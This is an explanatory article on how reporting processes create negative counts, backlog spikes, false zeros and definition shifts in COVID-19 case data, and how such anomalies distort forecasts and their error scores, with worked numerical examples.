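# Negative counts and reporting spikes in epidemic case data, and how cleaning them changes forecast error

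## How daily case counts are produced and how forecasts of them are scored

During an epidemic, public health agencies publish counts of confirmed infections, and forecasters use them to predict counts for the coming days or weeks. Each case passes through a clinic, a laboratory and several layers of administration before it reaches a national figure, so the counts depend on how cases are reported as well as on how many people are infected. During the COVID-19 pandemic, which supplies most of the evidence on the subject, some places reported a negative number of new cases on the day of a correction, and others reported weeks of old cases in a single day. A value like this, which reflects the reporting process rather than the course of the epidemic, is called an *anomaly*.

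Forecasters often remove anomalies from a series before fitting a model to it. They can't easily tell whether this improves their forecasts, partly because the data they check forecasts against come from the same reporting process as the series.

### From an infection to a national total

Suppose that someone catches the virus on 1 March. Symptoms begin on the 5th and the person takes a test on the 7th. The laboratory finds the virus on the 8th and tells the local health department, which enters the case on the 9th. The national total goes up by one on 10 March, nine days after the infection. (These dates are invented, but the order is typical.)

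*Timeliness of notification systems for infectious diseases*, a systematic literature review, divides the administrative part of this chain into three levels: from physician or laboratory to the local health department, from there to a regional department, and from there to the national authority. The details differ by country. *High Probability of Long Diagnostic Delay in Coronavirus Disease 2019 Cases* reports that in Japan in early 2020, a physician who suspected COVID-19 notified a public health centre, which collected the sample and sent it to a prefectural institute for testing.

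The delays also differ a good deal. *Patient Characteristics and Public Health Office Factors Associated With Long Reporting Delay* covers 12,399 patients in the Japanese city of Sapporo. The mean time from first symptoms to the report of a positive test was 3.2 days for cases linked to another case and 3.7 days for the rest. *Optimizing surveillance post-pandemic* found that in the Philippines in early 2023, COVID-19 results took a median of 3 days to get back to the place that took the sample, while severe respiratory infections in the hospital-based system took a median of 20 days to reach the regional health office. In Brazil, the median delay from the onset of severe respiratory illness to entry in the national database was 11 days, according to *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives*. These delays are measured to different points in the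 reporting chain, so they can't be used to rank the three countries. Because of such delays, a daily count can't be read as the number of people infected that day.

An agency has to choose which date to assign to a case. *How Should We Present the Epidemic Curve for COVID-19?* (Soucy, Buchan and Brown, 2021) lists five options: the date of infection, symptom onset, sample collection, laboratory test or public report. The infection date would be best, but it is rarely known, so health authorities commonly used symptom onset as the nearest measurable substitute. Outside trackers, such as Johns Hopkins University's widely used one, mostly used the report date, in part because they could not always get more detailed data.

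The choice of date can reverse the apparent direction of an epidemic. On 1 April 2020, Ontario's curve by "episode date" (the date of symptom onset or, if that was missing, the next date on file) seemed to have peaked in mid-March and to be falling fast. The curve by report date correctly showed that cases were still rising. The province knew of 2,793 cases at that point. Using data extracted on 20 May, Soucy and colleagues counted 2,772 cases up to 1 April by report date but 5,922 by episode date, because many people who fell ill in late March entered the system only in April.

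A series by report date does not drop artificially in the most recent days. But when something goes wrong in the reporting chain, the effect appears on the day the report comes out, regardless of when the infections occurred.

### Totals and differences

Write C(t) for the *cumulative count*, the total number of cases reported up to and including day t. The *daily count* is

x(t) = C(t) − C(t−1).

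For much of the pandemic, the people who assembled COVID-19 datasets copied running totals from government sources, so daily counts had to be calculated from those totals. *Reliability of COVID-19 data* describes a team of about 120 volunteers who entered the cumulative total for US counties every day from March 2020. Johns Hopkins did the same on a larger scale, and forecasters subtracted each day's total from the next day's to get new deaths, as *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* explains. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also gathered figures from state and local websites. According to CDC's *Weekly United States COVID-19 Cases and Deaths by State* (2026), a team checked the figures overnight and added up the county counts to get state totals. When two official sources for a county disagreed, the team used the higher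 number unless the state told it otherwise.

Copying totals has a real advantage: a collector who misses Tuesday still has the right total on Wednesday. But the method mixes two quantities. Let n(t) be the cases newly reported on day t, and r(t) the net correction that the agency makes that day to everything it reported earlier. Then

x(t) = n(t) + r(t),

and someone who sees only the totals cannot separate the two parts. If the agency removes more old cases than it adds new ones, x(t) is negative. CDC warns users of its weekly dataset about exactly this. A tally of individual patient records by date of onset can never fall below zero, but a difference between two published totals can.

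Two collectors can also report different daily counts for the same country. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Daily Number of Reported COVID-19 Cases in 191 Countries*, divided the Johns Hopkins count by the World Health Organization (WHO) count for each day from January 2020 to December 2022. The average ratio lay between 0.9 and 1.1 in only 60 of the 191 countries. For Afghanistan on 31 March 2022, for example, the two sources gave 264 and 220 new cases. Some of this disagreement is probably in the timing of reports rather than the number of cases, since a batch entered a day apart in the two datasets pushes the ratio away from 1 on both days. Timing differences still matter for daily forecasts, because timing is part of what the forecaster is trying to predict.

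### One week seen on two dates

Every value in such a series has two dates, the day it describes and the day it was published. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that distributes epidemic data, stores both. In an example from Delphi's *Date Coding and Revisions*, an estimate of COVID-related doctor visits in Pennsylvania on 1 May 2020 first came out on 5 May and could change as more visit records arrived. A change to a published value is a *revision*. The whole series as it stood on a given date is a *data vintage*, a term economic forecasters also use.

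The table below shows invented data for one week in two vintages. The total on the Sunday before was 1,000 in the earlier vintage and 900 in the later one.

| Day | Total, seen the next Monday | Daily count, seen the next Monday | Total, seen a week later | Daily count, seen a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1,100 | 100 | 980 | 80 |
| Tuesday | 1,210 | 110 | 1,070 | 90 |
| Wednesday | 1,330 | 120 | 1,170 | 100 |
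| Thursday | 1,290 | −40 | 1,290 | 120 |
| Friday | 1,420 | 130 | 1,420 | 130 |
| Saturday | 1,560 | 140 | 1,560 | 140 |
| Sunday | 1,700 | 140 | 1,700 | 140 |

On Thursday the agency added 120 new cases and deleted 160 duplicates, so the cumulative total fell by 40. A week later it had traced the duplicates to the days on which it first counted them, 100 in earlier weeks and 20 each on that Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The original and revised data have the same cumulative totals from Thursday on, but different totals for earlier days. Adding the daily counts up into a week hides the negative number, but the weekly count is still 700 in the original data and 800 in the revised data, because the original also subtracts the 100 duplicates first counted in earlier weeks.

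Real revisions can be much larger. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that Ohio's data on 15 February 2021 contained a huge spike in reported deaths, and that the 22 February version assigned those deaths to earlier dates. Revisions continued after the emergency ended. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured how much the newest available figure for US COVID-19 hospital admissions was later revised, across states and weeks of the 2024/25 season. The figure changed by at most 1% in 20% of cases and by more than 25% in 18%.

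Anyone who tests a forecasting method on old data has to say which vintage of the data it received. The review *Forecasting* (2020) uses "pseudo real time" for tests that use data up to the forecast date but take them from the latest vintage. These tests give the method corrections that nobody had at the time. Ray and colleagues avoided this by fitting only to data available on the day of each forecast.

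### Error measures and the last-value baseline

Researchers score a forecast by comparing it with observed values, called its *target data*. The usual benchmark is the *last-value baseline*, which repeats the most recent observed value. On the Sunday in the table, it predicts 140 cases for each of the next three days. If the agency then reports 160, 100 and 200 cases, the baseline misses by 20, 40 and 60.

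With y for an observed value, f for the forecast and N for the number of forecasts, the *mean absolute error* is

MAE = (1/N) Σ |y − f| = (20 + 40 + 60) / 3 = 40 cases.

The *root mean squared error* squares each miss before averaging, which gives large misses more weight:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (y − f)²] = √[(400 + 1,600 + 3,600) / 3] ≈ 43.2 cases.

The *mean absolute percentage error* divides each miss by the observed value, so that large and small places become comparable:

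MAPE = (100%/N) Σ |y − f| / |y| = (12.5% + 40% + 30%) / 3 = 27.5%.

It has no value at all if one of the observed counts is zero.

These three measures need a single number as the forecast. Most epidemic forecasts now come as a set of quantiles, that is, a median together with intervals that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The standard measure for them is the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out in full. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

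IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end of the interval, if y lies outside it).

A forecaster can't win by making the intervals very wide, because width costs points, or by making them very narrow, because misses cost more. For K intervals and a median m, the combined score is

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the K intervals. Lower is better. Say a forecast has a median of 140 and one 80% interval from 110 to 170, so α is 0.2, and the agency reports 200. The interval score is 60 + 10 × 30 = 360, and the WIS is (30 + 36) / 1.5 = 44. Had the agency reported 160, inside the interval, the WIS would have been about 10.7. With a median and no intervals the WIS is just the absolute error, and like the MAE it comes in units of cases. A place with many cases therefore dominates an average unless the analyst adjusts for size.

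The baseline also needs intervals to be compared on this score. Ray and colleagues use the latest weekly value as the median and take the spread from all earlier week-to-week changes, counting each once as a rise and once as a fall. They set any negative predictions to zero. Researchers often report a *relative WIS*, scaled so that the baseline scores 1 and forecasts better than the baseline score below 1.

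The baseline is harder to beat than it looks. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored forecasts of weekly cases from July 2020 to December 2021. Only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline for states and territories.

### Three meanings of normalisation

The word "normalised" appears often in papers on epidemic forecasting, where it can refer to any of three operations on case counts. Our World in Data's *Data on COVID-19 (coronavirus)* contains the results of all three in neighbouring columns.

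*Repair* changes only the anomalous values. Our World in Data replaces a negative daily count with a missing value, so Thursday's −40 would become a blank. *Smoothing* replaces every value with a local average or an estimated trend. The same dataset includes a seven-day rolling average, for example. *Rescaling* changes the units or the distribution of the whole series. Examples include cases per million people, logarithms, and z-scores, which subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.

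Smoothing, rescaling and taking logarithms have quite different effects on the duplicates in the table's earlier vintage. Smoothing without first repairing the counts gives a seven-day average of 100 on Sunday, against 114 in the corrected vintage, so the error is less visible but affects a whole week of averages. Rescaling to a population of two million turns −40 into −20 per million, which is just as impossible, and −40 has no logarithm. A claim that normalisation lowered forecast error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which operation the researchers performed.

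### Reporting and forecasting in 2026

Weekly case counts have mostly replaced daily ones. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control switched in December 2020. CDC switched in the week of 18 October 2022, according to its *Trends in Number of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths in the US*, and stopped collecting aggregate case counts on 11 May 2023. On 25 August 2023, WHO told its member states that it no longer needed daily figures. Some countries report only once every 14 days, and many report nothing. For the four weeks to 26 July 2026, WHO (2026) lists 34,248 new cases from 55 countries.

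Some series still contain daily counts. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) modelled daily cases and hospitalisations through the 2025 season, using counts that rose substantially in the following week's data.

US forecasters had moved away from predicting cases before the daily counts stopped. Lopez and colleagues report that in November 2020, as the winter wave began, the 95% intervals of the combined forecast contained fewer than half of the outcomes for states and territories, even one week ahead. After similar failures in later surges, CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub now collects many teams' forecasts of weekly hospital admissions, as CDC's *Behind the Model* explains, and since June 2025 it has also collected forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due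 to COVID-19. Influenza forecasters predict weekly admissions too, and 36 groups contributed to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) in the second week of November. Newer research such as *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) uses the same kind of target.

Weekly admissions also have reporting problems. In that November release, CDC named 30 states in which fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week. Our World in Data still warns of sudden spikes and negative values in its weekly case chart, *Weekly confirmed COVID-19 cases* (2026), updated on 5 December 2026. Most experiments on cleaning used daily cases from the first years of the pandemic, so their results apply to today's weekly admissions only to the extent that the two kinds of series have similar errors.

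## Negative counts, spikes, false zeros and other irregularities

Most irregular values in case data come from routine administrative work, such as deleting duplicate records or catching up after a weekend. The cause matters to forecasters because it determines which other days are also wrong, and whether their counts are too high or too low.

### Negative counts

Santa Barbara County, California, had a total of 2,742 COVID-19 cases on 26 June 2020 and 2,712 the next day, so the daily count for 27 June was −30. According to Majeed, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Period Curve Fitting Model*, a correction had changed the total for 27 June but not the totals for the days before it. The whole correction, r(t) in x(t) = n(t) + r(t), is counted on one day, although the mistakes it corrects may go back weeks. A typing error can also produce a negative count. If someone enters Tuesday's total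 50 too high and gets Wednesday's right, Tuesday's count is 50 too high and Wednesday's is 50 too low.

*Dataset of COVID-19 outbreak and potential predictive features in the USA* cites its data supplier, USAFacts, to explain why some counties had negative counts. According to USAFacts, agencies lower their totals when they re-examine medical records and get a more accurate number. *Why Wisconsin's COVID Data Is Getting Cleaned Up and What That Means* (Cushman, 2021) describes one such revision. Wisconsin's health department was merging duplicate records and moving some cases from "confirmed" to "probable" because they rested only on an antigen test. Over 5 and 6 March 2021, the total for Fond du Lac County fell by 53, from 12,026 to 11,973, and nearly three dozen other counties had similar drops that month. Fond du Lac's health officer wasn't surprised, since the state's total had been higher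 than the county's own for some time.

Wisconsin's negative counts appeared when they did because the winter wave had receded, which gave staff time to check old records and left fewer new cases to offset the deletions. Statewide, Wisconsin reported 556 new cases over the two days in March. Counties with negative counts had lost at least 331 cases between them, so the state must really have added at least 887, and its reported count was far too low even though it was positive.

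Agencies also move cases from one area to another, or stop counting some of them. When the volunteers described in *Reliability of COVID-19 data* could not explain a fall in a county's total, they assumed the state had reassigned the cases to another county. Luxembourg stopped counting non-residents in August 2020, which led to negative counts of cases and deaths on 28 August, according to *Country disclaimers*, a set of notes on national data from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). The same notes record a negative count for Ireland on 15 February 2022, when the authorities corrected nearly eight weeks of cases at once.

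A much larger negative count came from France. The country's testing database gave each person a pseudonym calculated from personal details, so that someone who took several tests in a short period would count as one case. But if two test sites typed a name differently, the same person got two pseudonyms and was counted as two cases, as Santé publique France's *Des indicateurs plus précis pour le suivi des cas confirmés de Covid-19* explains. The health authorities standardised the spelling rules and recalculated the figures for the previous three months.

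France's cumulative count of COVID-19 cases fell from 5,917,397 on 19 May 2021 to 5,568,551 the next day, according to the health ministry bulletins *Point de situation COVID-19 n°477* and *Point de situation COVID-19 n°478* (Direction générale de la santé, 2021). The ministry listed 15,415 new cases on 20 May, but subtracting the totals gives −348,846, so the correction removed 364,261 cases, or about 6% of the total. Santé publique France found that the correction reduced the incidence rate by 12% but barely changed the shape of the epidemic curve. The recalculated series was usable, but daily counts derived from the published totals included an impossible negative count on 20 May and were too high for the three months before it.

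### Spikes from backlog releases

A spike usually means that an agency has added many old cases to the total at once. ECDC's notes give several causes. On 7 May 2020, France reported more than 3,200 cases because laboratories that had just joined the system sent in positive tests going back to 16 March. From 18 January, the Dutch public health institute fell behind with incoming reports. It switched to a new data feed on 8 February and then reported a very high number of cases for that week.

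A spike caused by a backlog normally follows a period of counts that are too low, because the backlogged cases are missing from earlier days. In autumn 2020, for example, a technical problem in the United Kingdom held back cases from 24 September to 1 October, and ECDC warned on 3 October that they would appear over the coming days. This made the late September counts too low and the early October counts too high. At the end of September, nobody outside the system could have told from the numbers that cases were missing.

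A backlog can also be spread over many days. Ireland's counts were too high for two weeks in April 2020, because the authorities mixed cases from samples taken between 19 March and 1 April with current ones. In Sweden, one laboratory began having trouble reporting in January 2022, and its old cases entered the national data between weeks 23 and 39 of that year. The last batch contained 9,496 cases from tests done more than seven months earlier, in January and early February. Someone looking for a single extreme day would probably miss both episodes.

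Data collectors sometimes move a backlog to the correct dates afterwards, as happened with Ohio's deaths in February 2021. Johns Hopkins University tried to do this for large backlogs of deaths when it knew the dates, but *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* notes that some backlogs remained in the final dataset. For Massachusetts, Johns Hopkins spread a group of probable cases reported on 12 June 2020 over the previous eight weeks. It also redistributed 680 cases that laboratories had failed to report before December 2020, but did not explain how. Majeed and colleagues call backlogs hard to fix because they follow no pattern. They corrected the backlogs in their data by hand, using reports from county and state health departments.

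### False zeros and catch-up days

When an agency publishes no update, a collector who copies its running total records the same number as the day before. Subtracting one total from the other then gives zero new cases, although the day's count is actually missing.

*Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects* (Simpson, Lauren and colleagues, 2022) compared two sources of case data for Middlesex County, the most populous county in Massachusetts. The Johns Hopkins data had zeros on eight holidays between Thanksgiving 2020 and Columbus Day 2021, and on every weekend day from 3 July 2021. The state's own records were blank on those days. Riverside County in California also published nothing at weekends, according to Majeed and colleagues. Cases from these days appear in the next report, so zeros on Saturday and Sunday usually come before a high count on Monday. *Development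 of the United States Environmental Protection Agency's Facilities Status Dashboard* found that counts peaked on Mondays in some counties and Tuesdays in others.

A holiday can also lower a count without reducing it to zero. France reported 3,155 new cases after a Monday holiday in May 2021, compared with a seven-day average of 10,709 (EU Reporter, *French COVID-19 cases, patient numbers and deaths fall further*, 2021).

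*Reliability of COVID-19 data* includes an example of false zeros, a catch-up and a negative count within nine days. The table gives new cases for the same place from three collectors.

| 2020 | Collector A | Collector B | Collector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 23 April | 87 | 46 | 41 |
| Friday 24 April | 167 | 41 | 0 |
| Saturday 25 April | 0 | 28 | 64 |
| Sunday 26 April | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Monday 27 April | 0 | 23 | 44 |
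| Tuesday 28 April | −59 | 21 | 0 |
| Wednesday 29 April | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Thursday 30 April | 67 | 19 | 67 |
| Friday 1 May | 0 | 48 | 0 |

Collectors A and B both counted 294 cases over the nine days, and both had reached 195 by the Tuesday, when A's −59 brought its total level with B's. But A's daily counts would look like an outbreak that peaked on Friday and vanished, while B's look fairly steady. Collector C seems to have the same data as B, combined into two-day totals. B's 28 and 36 for the weekend appear as 64 and 0, and its 19 and 48 as 67 and 0. C's zeros come after the combined counts, so a rule based on a zero followed by a peak would get the dates wrong.

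Real zeros exist too, of course, especially in small places and between waves. The number alone can't tell a forecaster which kind it is.

### Weekday cycles

Even when an agency reports every day, it usually reports fewer cases at weekends. Simpson and colleagues measured this in Middlesex County from March 2020 to November 2021 with a regression that compared the other days of the week with Sunday while allowing for the rise and fall of each wave. Case counts were about 1.75 to 2 times as high on weekdays as on Sundays, and 1.32 times as high on Saturdays. The number of tests in the state followed a similar pattern, but deaths had no consistent weekly cycle.

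The weekly cycle has been attributed partly to laboratory capacity and partly to when people prefer to get tested. A model can learn it because it is more regular than the other irregularities described here, but it changes over time. During the strictest restrictions in spring 2020, Middlesex reported more than twice as many cases on some weekdays as on Sundays. Between December 2020 and mid-March 2021, its Tuesday counts were 0.51 to 0.85 times its Sunday counts. Applying the spring weekday pattern to that winter's data would have adjusted Tuesdays in the wrong direction.

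Reporting schedules can also change. From September 2020, Sweden updated its daily data only from Tuesday to Friday. Because of a reporting delay, ECDC also asked users to treat each date in one week of Belgian, Spanish and Swedish data as one day earlier.

### Changes of definition

Suppose an agency reports 100 cases a day and then starts to accept another kind of test, which adds 30 more. The daily count rises to 130 and stays there, although no more people are infected than before. If the agency also adds the extra cases it would have counted under the new rule over the previous 200 days, the data show a spike of 6,000 on the day of the change. Deleting the spike leaves the shift from 100 to 130 in place.

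Slovakia's counts rose in this way on 18 May 2021, when its data began to include positive antigen tests as well as PCR tests. Turkey's counts had a shift and then a spike. For months Turkey had published only the number of "patients", meaning people with symptoms, but in November 2020 it went back to publishing all positive cases. On 10 December it added the missing earlier cases, which raised the total from 955,956 to 1,748,567, according to the AFP report *Turkey adjusts coronavirus cases up to 1.75 million* (Medical Xpress, 2020). The increase of 792,611 was about 26 times the 30,424 new infections that the ministry announced for that day. Only 5,918 of those 30,424 people had symptoms, according to Bianet's *Turkey updates coronavirus case count as 1.74 million*, so the broader definition made that day's count about five times as large.

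In the Chinese province of Hubei, the case definition changed twice in eight days. On 12 February 2020, the province began to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed clinically, for example from a chest scan, without a positive laboratory test. It reported 14,840 new cases that day, 13,332 of them diagnosed clinically. The University of Hong Kong's School of Public Health pointed out that some of these patients had been diagnosed days or weeks earlier. The World Health Organization (WHO) didn't know how to date them either, and its *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) included only laboratory-confirmed cases, with 1,820 new ones for the whole of China. The huge spike in Hubei's own figures is therefore missing from WHO's data.

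The national health authority dropped the clinical category on 19 February, and Hubei reported 349 new cases for that day, its lowest number since 25 January. According to China Services Info's *Feb 20 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*, the province had 628 new cases, 615 in Wuhan and 13 elsewhere, but subtracted 279 clinical cases that ten other places had removed after negative laboratory tests. The Himalayan Times' *China's Hubei reports 349 new coronavirus cases, lowest since Jan 25* notes that the province's daily figures always included such deductions. Officials soon decided that the removals had been a mistake. Malaysiakini's *Hubei province revises Feb 19 new cases tally to 775* gives a corrected count of 775, which is more than the 628 that restoring the 279 cases would produce. The original count was less than half the corrected one, but a check for negative values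 would have missed the error because 349 is positive.

### How common irregular values are

Negative counts are a small share of all values. *Reliability of COVID-19 data*, which compares US sources from 15 March to 30 June 2020, found that 0.77% of county case counts and 0.05% of state case counts were negative. Corrections are less likely to make a state count negative, because moving a case between two counties doesn't change the state total and a state has more new cases each day to offset a deletion. For deaths, 0.21% of county counts and 0.15% of state counts were negative. States had negative death counts more often than negative case counts, probably because there were fewer deaths each day to offset a correction.

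Even so, most county series contain at least one negative value. Madlock-Brown, Wilkens and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical, social, and policy factors in COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found one in about 66% of US counties, although negatives made up less than 1% of their data. The two results fit together. If each daily count has a 0.77% chance of being negative, independently of the others, the chance of at least one negative in 108 days is

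1 − (1 − 0.0077)^108 ≈ 57%,

and in 180 days it is about 75%. Real corrections come in clusters, so this is only a rough check, but it explains why someone who works with hundreds of county series will meet negative values all the time. A large county may have very few. Simpson and colleagues found three negative case counts in 20 months for Middlesex, between −16 and −69. One came when Massachusetts stopped counting people with only a positive antibody test as probable cases, which removed 8,051 cases statewide.

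Zeros and extreme values are much more common. *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026), a collection of epidemic datasets for testing forecasting methods, gives the percentages for 14 series.

| Series | Area | Form | Zeros (%) | Outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, US | State | Daily | 12.05 | 10.84 |
| COVID-19 cases, US | Hospital referral region | Daily | 11.81 | 11.05 |
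| COVID-19 cases, Canada | Province or territory | Daily | 38.23 | 9.87 |
| COVID-19 cases, Australia | State or territory | Daily | 52.09 | 18.67 |
| COVID-19 cases, Italy | Region | Daily | 4.52 | 12.17 |
| Share of COVID-19 tests positive, US | State | Daily | 0.73 | 3.06 |
| COVID-19 admissions, US (health department) | State | Daily | 0.53 | 9.85 |
| COVID-19 admissions, US (Community Profile Report) | State | Daily, smoothed | 0.00 | 9.96 |
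| COVID-19 inpatient visits, US | State | Daily, smoothed | 5.21 | 7.46 |
| COVID-19 outpatient visits, US | State | Daily, smoothed | 4.50 | 6.64 |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like illness, US | State | Daily, smoothed | 0.87 | 9.74 |
| Deaths from pneumonia, flu or COVID-19, US | State | Weekly | 0.04 | 10.05 |
| Influenza-like illness rate, US | State, DC or New York City | Weekly | 3.41 | 6.49 |
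| Hospitalisation rate for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), US | Parts of 14 states | Weekly | 35.71 | 8.80 |

It would be a mistake to read the last column as an error rate, and Lyu and colleagues warn that the percentages do not identify causes. Their filter looks at the non-zero values and marks those that lie far outside the middle half of the data. With Q1 for the 25th percentile, Q3 for the 75th and IQR for the distance between them, an outlier is any value

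below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR.

The 1.5 × IQR rule flags about 0.7% of values in normally distributed data. Epidemic data aren't normally distributed, because long quiet periods alternate with short, steep waves. If Q1 is 100 cases a day and Q3 is 500, the limits are −500 and 1,100. The rule then flags every day of a real winter wave above 1,100 cases but misses a count of −40, which is certainly wrong.

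Most of the outliers in the table's series for smoothed admissions, weekly deaths and daily state case counts are probably the peaks of waves rather than reporting errors. The admissions series has no zeros, and smoothing would have flattened most one-day errors, yet 9.96% of its values are outliers. The share is 10.05% for weekly deaths, which the US statistics office assigns to the week of death rather than the week of the report. Both shares are close to the 10.84% for daily state case counts, which have many more reporting problems.

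The zeros are harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues list weekends, batch reporting, the suppression of small counts for privacy and periods of little disease as possible causes. Several Australian states had almost no infections for long periods in 2020 and 2021, so much of Australia's 52% is probably genuine. US hospital referral regions are much smaller than most states and should have more days without a case, but their share of zeros is almost the same, so many of the US zeros may be days without a report.

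### What weekly totals remove

Forecasters often add daily counts up into weeks to avoid these problems. The sum of seven daily counts is the total at the end of the week minus the total at the end of the week before:

x(1) + x(2) + … + x(7) = C(7) − C(0).

Let C(t) be the cumulative total on day t, and let each daily count be the difference between successive totals. The daily counts for a week then add up to C(7) − C(0), because the totals in between cancel out. A weekly sum therefore removes most of the weekday cycle, a false zero on Wednesday that Thursday's report makes up for, and a typing error that someone corrects before the week ends. It doesn't remove errors in C(0) or C(7).

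The day on which a week starts can affect weekly case counts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* explains that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub counted weeks from Sunday to Saturday. If a county reports no cases at weekends and adds them to Monday's report, Sunday's cases stay in the right week but Saturday's move to the next one. With 100 cases every Saturday, each week gains as many as it loses. If the number rises from 100 on one Saturday to 150 on the next, the week ending on the second Saturday gains 100 cases and loses 150, so its count is 50 too low.

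Weekly totals still contain backlogs and corrections that go back further than a week. France was reporting about 12,000 new cases a day in May 2021, so a weekly total that included the correction would still have been around −280,000. Sweden reported its last 9,496 cases in a single week, some of them eight months late. A change of definition affects weekly totals as much as daily ones, because the new definition applies to every day after the change.

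Smaller corrections also remain but are harder to notice. In the invented week in the earlier table, the total was 700 instead of 800, and the only sign of the problem was Thursday's −40 in the daily data.

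## How one anomalous value changes a forecast

The damage that one wrong count does to a forecast depends on how the forecasting method uses past data. Suppose a region reports weekly totals of 700, 700 and 1,400 cases, and half of the last total is a backlog release. The epidemic is steady, so the agency will report 700 cases in each of the next four weeks. Four simple rules give these forecasts:

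| Rule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last three weeks | 933 | 933 | 933 | 933 |
| Last-value baseline | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Straight line through the last two weeks | 2,100 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 4,200 |
| Growth factor from the last two weeks | 2,800 | 5,600 | 11,200 | 22,400 |

The last-value baseline repeats the spike, so its forecast is 700 cases too high every week. The growth rule divides the last total by the one before it, which gives a factor of 2, and multiplies by that factor each week. By the fourth week its forecast is 1,400 × 2⁴ = 22,400, or 32 times the correct value.

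One of the reference models in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* uses a rule like this, extrapolating multiplicatively from the last two observations. A longer window reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If growth in the example is measured over two weeks instead of one, it is a factor of √2 per week, and the four-week forecast is still 5,600.

The growth rule also goes wrong after the spike has passed. When the agency reports 700 cases the next week, the growth factor becomes 700/1,400 = ½, and the rule forecasts 350, 175, 88 and 44 cases for the following four weeks. The last-value baseline forecasts 700 for each of those weeks, which is correct again.

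### Fitted coefficients

An autoregressive model predicts each value from earlier ones. In the simplest version, with μ for the long-run average,

x(t) − μ = φ [x(t−1) − μ] + noise.

The coefficient φ is the share of one week's deviation from the average that carries over into the next week. Writing z(t) for the deviation x(t) − μ, the least-squares estimate is

φ̂ = Σ z(t) z(t−1) / Σ z(t−1)²,

where both sums run from the second week to the last.

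If weekly totals are 860, 780, 740, 720 and 710, and the average is known to be 700, the deviations from the average are 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10. Each deviation is half the one before, so φ̂ is exactly 0.5. We then add a backlog of 700 cases to one of the weeks.

| Data | Estimated φ | Forecast for week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No backlog | 0.50 | 705 |
| Backlog in week 3 | 0.15 | 701.5 |
| Backlog in week 5 | 0.91 | 1,347 |

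A backlog in week 3 brings the coefficient close to zero, because the spike is squared in the denominator but only multiplied by the ordinary values on either side of it in the numerator. The last week does not appear in the denominator, and a backlog there changes only one product in the numerator. In this case it raises the coefficient, but it would have lowered it if week 4 had been below average.

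In *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, Ledolter (1989) worked out the effect for a broader family of models that includes this one. An outlier adds to forecast error in two ways, by carrying over directly into the forecast and by biasing the coefficients. The last row of the table shows both. With the correct coefficient of 0.5, the forecast would have been 1,055, which is 350 too high. The biased coefficient adds another 292.

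Ledolter found that an outlier adds little to the forecast error unless it is close to the forecast origin, the last date in the data. Prediction intervals are much more sensitive, because an outlier anywhere in the series inflates the estimate of the noise. Chen and Liu (1993) describe the same difference between point forecasts and intervals. In the example, the backlog in week 3 moves the forecast by 3.5 cases, but the model's typical error on past data rises from zero to about 368 cases, so a 95% interval would extend about 720 cases on either side of the forecast.

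An anomaly therefore distorts a forecast most when it is the latest observation. It is also hardest to recognise then, because no later values show whether the jump lasted and the agency has had little time to revise the count.

### The intervals of the Forecast Hub's baseline

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's last-value baseline calculates its prediction intervals from past week-to-week changes and their negatives, so a spike can affect the intervals even though the baseline has no coefficients to bias.

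Suppose a region's weekly total has risen or fallen by 20 cases in each of the last ten weeks and now stands at 700. It then jumps to 1,400 because of a backlog and falls back to 700 a week later. The last column below gives the WIS, calculated from only the median and the 95% interval, if the week after the forecast has 700 cases.

| Time of forecast | Median | 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
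| Before the spike | 700 | 680 to 720 | 0.7 |
| Week of the spike | 1,400 | 1,057 to 1,743 | 483 |
| One week later | 700 | 0 to 1,400 | 23 |

In the week of the spike, the interval is much wider than before but still misses the outcome because it is centred on the wrong value. A week later, the median is exactly right, but the score is 35 times as bad as it was before the spike because four of the 24 values in the pool are now extreme: the rise of 700, the fall of 700 and the negatives of both.

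These values stay in the pool unless the agency revises the data. With the quantile method the Hub used, the interval would keep its full width for another eight weeks. It would not return to 20 cases on either side until 30 weeks after the spike, once the pool held enough ordinary changes to make the extreme ones rare.

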